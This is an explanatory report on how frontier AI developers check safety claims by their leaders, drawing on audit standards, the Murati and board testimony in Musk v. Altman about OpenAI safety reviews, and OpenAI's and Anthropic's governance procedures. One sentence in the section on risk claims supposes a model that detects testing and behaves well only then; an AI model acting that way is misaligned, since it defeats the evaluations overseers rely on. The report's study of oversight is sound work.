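# How AI companies check the safety claims made by their own leaders

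## What is a safety claim, and what does checking one involve?

A safety claim is a statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) company or its leaders about a model's risks, the tests and safeguards the company applied to it, or an incident. Chief executives and directors make such claims to boards, regulators, investors and the public. The claims with the widest consequences come from frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Leaders make some of these claims in interviews or testimony, and the companies publish others in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework describes which risks a developer tests for, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches one. A system card reports the tests, risks and safeguards for a particular model.

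People outside the company can read these documents but usually cannot see the evidence behind them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings. Some of this secrecy is justified, because details of a safeguard can help someone break it. Readers of corporate accounts face the same difficulty, so an outside auditor inspects the private records and publishes an opinion. In the United States, *AS 1105* sets out what counts as evidence for such an opinion. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Nobody who checks an AI safety claim has to follow it, but it is the most useful model available,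 because accountants have had to work out in detail how to test statements by a company's management.

### Five kinds of claim

What counts as evidence for a safety claim depends on what the leader has claimed. Most safety claims fall into one of five kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could confirm it | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff followed a procedure | "Our safety committee reviewed the model before release." | Dated minutes, the committee's papers, the release log | A release time earlier than the review; a required member who never saw the papers |
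| A test gave a result | "The model refused 98% of dangerous requests." | Raw outputs, the test questions, the model version; a second run by someone else | A second run with a different score; unreported runs; a test of some other version |
| A risk is low | "The model does not meaningfully help anyone to build a weapon." | In part: the written reasoning, the scenarios behind it, the record of earlier judgements | An ability that nobody tested for; a safeguard that outsiders break; actual harm |
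| An incident happened in a certain way | "We found the breach on Monday and closed it the same day." | System logs, messages from the time, the accounts of those affected | An outside record that contradicts the timeline |
| The company will do something | "We will pause if our safeguards are not good enough." | Later conduct; until then, signs of intent and ability | A deadline or trigger that passes without action |

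Claims about procedure, such as whether a committee met before a release, are the easiest to check, because a company that runs its procedures properly has dated records of them. Test results are nearly as easy to check, because another person can run the test again, which auditors call reperformance. But a score applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions, so a rerun on a later version may not show whether the original claim was true. Incidents cannot be rerun, so checking an account of one depends on records from the time, most of which the company holds, and on outsiders whose records the company cannot edit.

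No single record could settle whether a risk is low. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) gives several reasons. Many of the risks have no precedent and historical data are scarce, so developers often rely on forecasts. It is unclear how much laboratory tests reveal about how a model will behave in the world, and a model might at some point detect that it is being tested and follow its instructions only then. A period without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and the true figure is 5%. If each year is independent of the last, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% on the company's figure and about 60% on the true one. Ten such years would therefore be likely either way, and would favour the mistaken estimate by about three to two.

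Accountants meet a milder form of this problem in management's estimates, such as the value of an asset that nobody has tried to sell. One remedy in *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, is to check how reasonable similar judgements from earlier periods look in hindsight. The same check could work for an AI company's forecasts of what its next model will be able to do, because the results are known within months, but it would work much less well for forecasts of rare catastrophes.

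A leader's promise is neither true nor false when it is made, but a checker can still examine whether the company intends to keep it and is able to. Auditors ask the same two questions when a figure in the accounts depends on a future course of action. A budget, trained staff and a named person with authority to act are evidence of ability. Intent is harder to see, and a company can usually rewrite the document that contains the promise. Many safety promises are also conditional. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that Schuett examined all contained commitments to pause development and deployment if safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Somebody has to decide whether the measures are adequate, and those involved have strong incentives to decide that they are, because a pause would be extremely costly. Checking the promise therefore includes the difficult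 task of checking a judgement about risk.

### The vocabulary of checking

Several words for checking a claim differ in meaning. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not come only from the person who made it. Brundage and colleagues use the word for confirming one specific claim, commitment or property, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model.

In an audit, someone qualified systematically examines an organisation's records, activities and claims against stated criteria. An audit usually includes many separate verifications, as well as judgements about whether the organisation's practices meet the criteria.

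Assurance is a reasoned, evidence-based conclusion about how far the people who rely on a claim can trust it. The more an auditor has to take on the company's word, the less assurance the audit can give.

An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, for which a named person or body takes responsibility. Accountants also use the word for an outside practitioner's report on another party's claim. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020 defines it more narrowly as a statement, following a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces this definition.

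Certification is a third party's formal confirmation that a product, system or organisation meets the requirements of a published standard. Gaia-X's *Certification*, using the ISO vocabulary, defines it as third-party attestation limited to the standard's requirements, whereas assurance can concern any claim.

Except for "certification", these words don't specify who does the checking. *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, published by the British standards body BSI, allows assessment by a first, second or third party, which in practice means the company itself, an interested party such as a customer, or an independent outsider. A reader who sees "verified" in a system card still has to find out who verified the claim.

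### Taking a claim apart

Under PCAOB rules, auditors test the statement "these accounts are fair" by splitting it into assertions, including that recorded transactions occurred, that the accounts include everything they should, that the amounts are appropriate, and that the presentation is proper. Auditors may also use other assertions if those are good enough to reveal how a statement might be wrong, so the method carries over to other subjects.

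In an invented example, the chief executive of an AI company tells the board, "The model passed our pre-release safety review and its risk is low." This sentence contains at least four assertions.

One claim to check is that the review took place. A checker could test this by looking at the minutes, the version number of the model under review and the release log, and by asking the person who chaired the meeting. A signature on a form would be weak evidence. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for the auditing profession, warned auditors that a sign-off on a review provides little or no evidence by itself about whether the control worked. Its advice concerned financial controls, but the reasoning applies here. The checker needs to see what the reviewers looked at, which results they questioned and how they resolved the questions.

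The sentence also implies that the review covered everything required. To check this, the checker has to start from the safety framework in force on that date and look for a test that matches each requirement. The checker can't start from the review's own report, because it doesn't list tests that nobody ran. The best source may be an evaluator who planned a test but ran out of time. Even if every required test was run, the review is incomplete if the framework omits a dangerous ability.

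A check also covers whether the company reported the results accurately. Comparing the raw outputs and scoring sheets with the summary that reached the chief executive would show whether a figure changed on the way or whether someone reported the best of several runs. The evaluators who ran the tests can explain discrepancies, and an outsider can repeat some of the tests. Choosing the most suspicious results to retest is a good way to find errors, but under PCAOB rules an auditor may not generalize from such a selection to the rest. For that, the auditor needs a representative sample.

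The last assertion is that the results justify the judgement that the risk is low. The relevant record is the written argument from the results to that conclusion, including what "low" meant and any objections from staff. The relevant witness is a qualified person with no stake in the release who independently draws a conclusion from the same evidence. This assertion can be false even if all the earlier ones are true. The tests may have been too easy, the thresholds too generous, or the review too narrow. Brundage and colleagues describe an "abstraction error", in which someone assesses one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model that behaves well in tests can still be dangerous if the company's security is so poor that thieves could copy it.

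Across all four, some evidence is stronger than other evidence. PCAOB rules generally treat evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company rather than an internal one, when auditors obtain it directly rather than indirectly, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. Asking staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works. More evidence also doesn't make up for poor evidence. If ten managers have all read the same summary slide, their accounts add almost nothing to what the slide already shows.

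### The Three Lines Model

Much of this evidence never leaves the company, so it matters who inside the company examines it. Companies usually divide this work using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. Most listed companies have adopted the model, according to Schuett. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a revised version dated 8 July 2026.

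The first line is the teams that do the work and run the controls. In an AI company, these would be the researchers who train and test a model and the engineers who operate its safeguards. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the company's controls and risk management work, takes no management decisions and reports to the board. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) links reporting to the board with auditors' ability to raise problems without undue influence. Not every organisation has to have an internal audit department, but Schuett argues that frontier developers should.

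In the invented example, the first line would run the safety tests and the second would question whether they were the right tests. Internal audit would check whether a sample of past reviews had followed the framework. Schuett explains the distinction by saying that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells the board how much it can trust that report.

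The boundaries between the lines are less clear in practice. The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, complains that the 2026 wording of the second line is so broad that it is hard to say who falls outside it. The 2013 version gave examples, such as security, quality and compliance, but the new one gives none. He observes that an information security team runs its own controls and also monitors other people's. A safety team at an AI developer could easily be in the same position if it builds a model's safeguards and then judges whether they suffice. Whether a team's members assess their own work, and who can overrule them, is therefore a better guide to its independence than its name.

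### When the speaker runs the company

A safety claim by a chief executive is harder to check than the same claim by an equally honest engineer, because the chief executive has authority over the people who hold the evidence. PCAOB rules treat this as a distinct danger in financial audits, because managers can direct employees to take part in deception and can override controls that otherwise appear to work. Several employees may then give an auditor the same misleading explanation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. Safety evidence can suffer even when nobody falsifies it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off too early to keep a release on schedule.

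Leaders also tend to speak from summaries. Few chief executives run safety tests themselves, and a briefing may pass through several people before it reaches them, any of whom could drop a qualification. An honest leader can therefore make a false claim. The board is even further from the evidence. Schuett notes that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, which may be what the executives think the directors want to hear. A checker therefore needs to establish whether a claim was true, what the leader had read or heard before making it, and whether anything in that material should have prompted a question.

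Finally, the leader usually gains from a favourable answer, since a model that the company judges safe can go on sale. PCAOB rules list incentive or pressure among the conditions generally present when fraud occurs, and state that enough pressure can lead even otherwise honest people to commit it. It takes far less pressure to make someone read an ambiguous test result hopefully. The rules require auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and to keep asking for persuasive evidence whatever they believe about management. Auditors must also consider that a procedure good at catching mistakes may be bad at catching concealment. For example, repeating a safety test will expose a miscalculated score, but not a second test whose results someone left out of the file.

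## What happened when colleagues doubted safety statements by OpenAI's chief executive?

The best-documented case of someone inside an AI company checking a safety claim by its chief executive comes from OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer until 2024, described it in a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial). A federal court in Oakland, California, played the recording on 6 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had accused the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. Safety reviews were a side issue, but several witnesses described under oath what Altman had told them about such reviews.

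Journalists' reports of this testimony do not always agree. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she said this of Altman. The second version is more likely because that report also quotes her complaint that Altman told different people opposite things.

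### Murati's check

The claim that Murati checked was about OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release and was separate from the board of directors. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

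Peters describes the model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. A trial recap in the newsletter Big Technology, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. If so, the conversation probably took place in the months before the directors dismissed Altman. The identification is plausible, but a newsletter summary is weaker evidence than the deposition.

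Murati recalled Altman saying that the lawyers had decided the model could skip the review. She could check this by asking one person, Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. She found, in words Peters quotes, that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing." She called the difference a "misalignment".

The discrepancy means at least one of the two accounts was wrong or incomplete. It does not by itself prove that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood legal advice or repeated what another lawyer told him. Murati's "No" also answered a question about her own understanding. Neither Peters nor *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports Kwon's exact words to Murati or a response from Altman or Kwon. But Murati heard Altman's statement herself and raised it with the person best placed to know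 what the legal department had decided, so her sworn account deserves much more weight than a general complaint about Altman's honesty.

Murati then made sure that the model went through the safety board, which she said she did to be safe. This was sensible whether or not Altman was right, because an unnecessary review would have taken some time, while skipping a required one could have put a model on sale without a check that OpenAI's own procedure called for. The review didn't explain why Altman and the general counsel had given her different accounts.

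Peters mentions no written opinion from Kwon, no record of the discrepancy and no report of it to the directors. Murati may have taken some of these steps, since a short news story leaves out a great deal. If she didn't, her check protected only one model, because the next colleague to receive such an assurance from Altman would have had no record of the discrepancy. A rule that only the general counsel could exempt a model, in writing and with a copy to the safety board, would have made her inquiry unnecessary.

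*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of press accounts, reports that she expressed broader doubts about his leadership to the directors. It is unclear whether she told them about this particular conversation.

### What the directors had heard

By then some directors had doubts of their own. Tasha McCauley, a director until the upheaval of November 2023, testified that "smaller interactions" had made her doubt whether she could trust Altman. In one of her examples, reported by Courthouse News, Altman had told the directors that three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the deployment safety board, when only one had.

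The digest has a similar story about Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher and director. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. The two accounts probably describe the same episode, though they differ on what the committee was reviewing.

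This claim should have been easier to check than the one Altman made to Murati. Whether a model needs a review can depend on how someone reads a policy, but a committee's records should show whether it approved a product. Any director could have asked for the three approvals. McCauley and Toner could both say what Altman had told them, which makes a simple mishearing less likely. Their agreement on the number of approvals is weaker evidence, because both may have learned it from the same records.

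The directors also complained about things Altman had not told them. According to the digest, he did not disclose that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls this a deployment and lists it among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss him. The directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Toner says in Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication.

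Omissions like these are harder to catch than false statements, because directors can't check what they haven't been told. The remedy is to require notice of certain events in advance, such as any use of a model outside the company before the safety board approves it. Toner said she had grown used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

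She also compared making AI models to alchemy, said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she was right, the directors would have learned less about a model's risks than they might have supposed, even from a true statement that the safety board had reviewed it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a director, made a much broader accusation in a 52-page memo to the board. According to Peters, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, in a passage read aloud in a deposition. Sutskever wrote the memo before the dismissal, so the later dispute and the lawsuit cannot have influenced it. But the passage is his own description of Altman's conduct, and a reader would need the underlying messages and records to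 judge it. It is also not fully independent of the other accounts, because Toner testified that the move to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and Murati was also talking to directors.

### The dismissal and the return

The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. In a public statement, they said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. The statement did not identify any inaccurate claim by Altman, about safety or anything else. Fortune (2023) called the departure "mostly unexplained" at the time. A later message to employees, quoted by AIChief, said Altman's lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company.

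This vagueness made the decision hard for anyone else to judge. An employee who wanted to know whether Altman had misreported a safety review had no specific claim to check against the records. The directors may have had reasons for caution, including protecting their sources' confidentiality, but they were asking the staff to accept a serious accusation on trust.

After the board removed Altman, Murati became interim chief executive. Within days, more than 750 employees, with Murati listed first, had signed a letter criticizing the process the directors had followed and threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would lead.

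Altman soon returned to his post. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, kept his seat (Fortune, 2024). The same article covers a podcast in which Toner explained the removal much more bluntly than the board had. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright to the directors. Unlike her later deposition, the podcast was not sworn testimony.

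Murati testified that Altman was not always honest with her and had undermined her, but also that she wanted him to remain chief executive. She described her criticism of him as "completely management related". She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and thought they had not followed a process that anyone could trust. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Someone can believe both that a chief executive misstated a lawyer's advice and that removing him overnight would wreck the company, so Murati's support for Altman's return is weak evidence that his statement to her was true. Her support does make it harder to dismiss her testimony as the product of a long-standing wish to be rid of him. But she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI, which gives her an interest in how the public sees Altman.

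According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute" such a decision. They replied that it was too late to stop it. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the events that led to his dismissal. The company announced the outcome on 8 March 2024. According to its summary, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the previous directors and OpenAI's executives. The firm concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because their relationship had broken down. It also found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

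The summary also stated that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This can still be consistent with the evidence about the safety board if the directors acted because they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about the safety reviews. A director may lose confidence in a chief executive who misreports which reviews have taken place, even with no reason to think that a product is dangerous.

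The summary does not show whether WilmerHale read its evidence in that way. OpenAI published neither a full report nor the documents and interviews behind the conclusions. The summary does not say whether Altman told the directors that three products had passed the review, whether they had in fact passed, or what he had said to Murati about Kwon. OpenAI had commissioned the inquiry, and outsiders could not test its conclusion.

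Zilis criticised this outcome at the trial. According to Robertson and colleagues, her greatest concern was her impression that the firm OpenAI hired had not told the public what really happened. She is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. She had also left the board before the dismissal and took no part in it. But her complaint that the public lacked the full findings doesn't depend on her credibility, because anyone can see how little OpenAI released.

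### What the trial decided

Musk's lawyers used former colleagues' accounts to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports both sides' closing arguments. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants could not win. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that no document and no other witness supported Musk, while the documents and "every other important witness" supported Altman. Eddy was comparing the two men as witnesses in a dispute about OpenAI's mission and money, so her argument did not directly answer Murati's account of the safety board.

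Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at the company, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. That was a fair point against Musk, who presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, but it is irrelevant to whether Altman described particular reviews accurately.

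The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that they found Musk had brought his claims too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

OpenAI won the case on the time limit, so the court did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors, and OpenAI did not have to show that his statements about the safety board were accurate. The evidence against him consists of sworn accounts from people who worked with him and a memo by one of them, and no court has ruled on whether those accounts are right.

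### Relying on one colleague

Murati's inquiry shows that checking a chief executive's safety claim can take little time and effort. She needed one conversation with the right person, and the model went for review before anyone had settled the disagreement. An audit department or outside evaluator could not easily have acted faster.

But the check depended on conditions that OpenAI could not count on. Murati, who already knew Altman well, had to doubt him enough to ask Kwon, the general counsel. Kwon had to give her an answer that conflicted with Altman's. Murati also needed the authority to send the model to the safety board despite what Altman had told her. A junior engineer who heard the same assurance might have had no easy way to question the general counsel and no power over the release.

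People who privately doubt a leader's statements may also not publicly support others who act on similar doubts. Murati was willing to check a statement about one model, but she did not support the directors who had acted on such doubts. In deposition testimony quoted by Big Technology, Toner said that Murati had waited during the crisis to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it. Toner thought Murati had not wanted to explain to her own team what part her conversations with directors had played in the dismissal. Murati might well answer that the directors had never given her an adequate justification to defend.

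A single case cannot show how often Altman's statements were wrong, or how often his colleagues checked them. Murati gave her account under oath only because Musk sued over something else and lawyers in that case questioned her about Altman's honesty. If another OpenAI executive accepted a similar assurance and let a model skip its review, there may be no record of the discrepancy. OpenAI's directors have since set up a safety committee, but if it learned about reviews only from the chief executive, it would be no more able to check what he said than the directors who heard about the three approvals.

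## Who inside an AI company approves and checks safety statements?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how a safety assessment gets from the people who test a model to the people who decide whether to release it. At both companies, specialists write the assessment, executives accept or reject it, and directors oversee the executives. The companies differ mainly in what the directors see and when, which largely determines whether a director could catch a false statement by the chief executive.

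### From test to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Before a release, staff run automated tests and write a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several departments. The group decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for particular safeguards. It can also ask for more evidence, such as trials with human experts or tests by outsiders.

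For a model that has reached a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, which protections apply and how well they work, how much risk remains, and any notable limits of the information. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or conclude that they are not good enough and propose others. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the group cannot block a release.

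This process leaves records that a checker can use. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group, the group's decisions, and its reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who has read both the recommendation and the published system card can point out if the card is more optimistic.

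The advisory group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Murati checked a question of this kind when she heard that the lawyers had exempted a model from review. Today, a colleague who doubted such an exemption could ask the group to rule on it. The exemption might be genuine, because the framework applies only to deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses, which excludes many minor updates.

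OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it the company commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. A checker can then test a claim of low risk against that record. For example, the reasoning might depend on a safeguard that outsiders have not managed to break. If somebody breaks it, the chief executive can no longer rely on the old conclusion, and anyone who has read the record can see why.

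Formal roles are of little use if the people who run the tests are too few or depend too much on the product teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a dispute over whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, a team for assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists. The roles may also change, since the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

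### The Safety and Security Committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. When OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return, Altman was one of the four directors who led it, along with Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees also sat on the committee, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. It could only make recommendations to the full board.

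That committee was poorly suited to check a statement by Altman, because he would have helped judge his own claim alongside people who worked for him. The employees knew about the tests, but they could have shared that knowledge as witnesses rather than members.

OpenAI changed the arrangement within four months. *An update on our safety & security practices*, published on 16 September 2024, made the committee independent and named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, together with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman was no longer a member, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. The committee also gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns.

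In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, on conditions that covered the committee's powers. The committee remains part of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

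These conditions fix a weakness in the 2024 version, which OpenAI's board could have rewritten at any time. They also mean that executives cannot answer an objection from the committee just by showing that a model passed the company's tests. The conditions do less to improve the quality of the committee's information, because a chair who receives everything the company's directors receive will also receive any mistakes in it.

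The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A director with that view has good reason to question a reassuring briefing. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", so even he, as a member, does not ask outsiders to treat the committee's existence as proof of safety.

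### Approval at Anthropic

Anthropic makes its broadest statements about risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, describes the procedure for writing and reviewing them. The company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

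The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors.

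The internal comments are the most useful part of this package. If a biologist at Anthropic thinks the weapons tests were too easy, the directors can read that criticism as well as the executives' conclusion. OpenAI's 2024 account of its committee's briefings contains no similar promise about dissent. But Anthropic's directors ordinarily see the criticism only after the chief executive has decided, so although they can still intervene, they would be reversing a decision.

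The order changes if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by a marginal risk argument, that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. This exception is sensible, since a company can use the argument to excuse almost any risk that a rival also takes. OpenAI addresses the same problem by limiting when it may adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must admit the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

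Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, interprets the scaling policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives reports that the company has broken it. An employee who thinks the company interpreted a rule too loosely may therefore be complaining to the person who made that interpretation. Anthropic partly solves this problem by letting employees report to others instead.

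The officer and the chief executive also have more discretion than they once had. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the policy's initial version, which tied the commitment to pause to defined levels of capability. The July 2026 policy limits its firm commitment to delay to certain situations, such as when the company has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors. An employee can more easily show that executives broke a fixed rule than that they misjudged costs and benefits.

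Other checks come after approval. Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Each report must also discuss noteworthy cases in which the company departed from the safeguards described in the previous one. This resembles an auditor's review of past estimates, except that the company checks itself.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the public version omits information that matters to the overall risk and the report covers a "highly capable" model. The bar for "highly capable" is very high. For example, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The trust can request a review at other times, a power it has had since April 2026 according to Anthropic (2026), and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not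 have a financial interest in Anthropic or family or romantic ties to anyone there. Anthropic shares the report with them within a week of giving it to the board, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could find that the chief executive approved a report before the internal comments were ready, but they do not assess whether the report underestimated a risk.

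### The trust and the founders

Anthropic's directors can overrule the chief executive, so it matters who chooses them. According to the company's filings for its planned stock market listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company's success. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic intends to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

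The trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees concluded that he had misled them about a safety test, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace enough directors with people who would. The threat of doing so is powerful in a serious dispute but poorly suited to correcting one doubtful sentence in a report.

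The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company of their own, in which each continuing founder has one vote. Those matters include electing the directors the trust does not choose. This share protects the founders' influence over the people who oversee the approval of Risk Reports, but gives the founders no formal part in approving them. The seven include Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and chairs the board.

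A close and more sceptical reading of the filing, in the newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If this is right, the trust is a strong check on one or two executives but a much weaker check on beliefs that most of the company shares, which could well include over-optimism about a model.

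The board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) lists the committee's members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic. Under the July policy's approval steps, a Risk Report goes to the whole board and the trust, and the steps do not mention the committee.

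### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers' 2025 frameworks describe decisions by management. In February Google DeepMind listed several internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could review and approve the plan for a model that reached a warning threshold. The same month, Meta gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In August xAI described a system of "risk owners" responsible for particular risks.

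These roles show who might approve a safety statement, but they are little help in finding out what the directors of Meta, xAI or Google's parent company heard about a model. All three companies have had more than a year to change their arrangements. Their leaders have since signed an agreement under which an independent committee of directors would receive safety reports.

### The White House Accord

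President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The voluntary accord has four layers of controls and audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published material relevant to each layer.

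| Layer of the accord | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment | Capability tests, safeguards and monitoring, with a safety review before each new stage | Tests, safeguards and monitoring, which the company describes in its Risk Reports |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Legal and compliance reviews; a yearly assessment of the *Frontier Governance Framework* | A regular internal review of how the company applies its policy; the policy does not name a team |
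| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Outside tests of models and safeguards when OpenAI decides that a release warrants them | A yearly outside review of procedure; outside review of Risk Reports in some cases |
| An independent board committee that receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | A safety and risk committee with two members |

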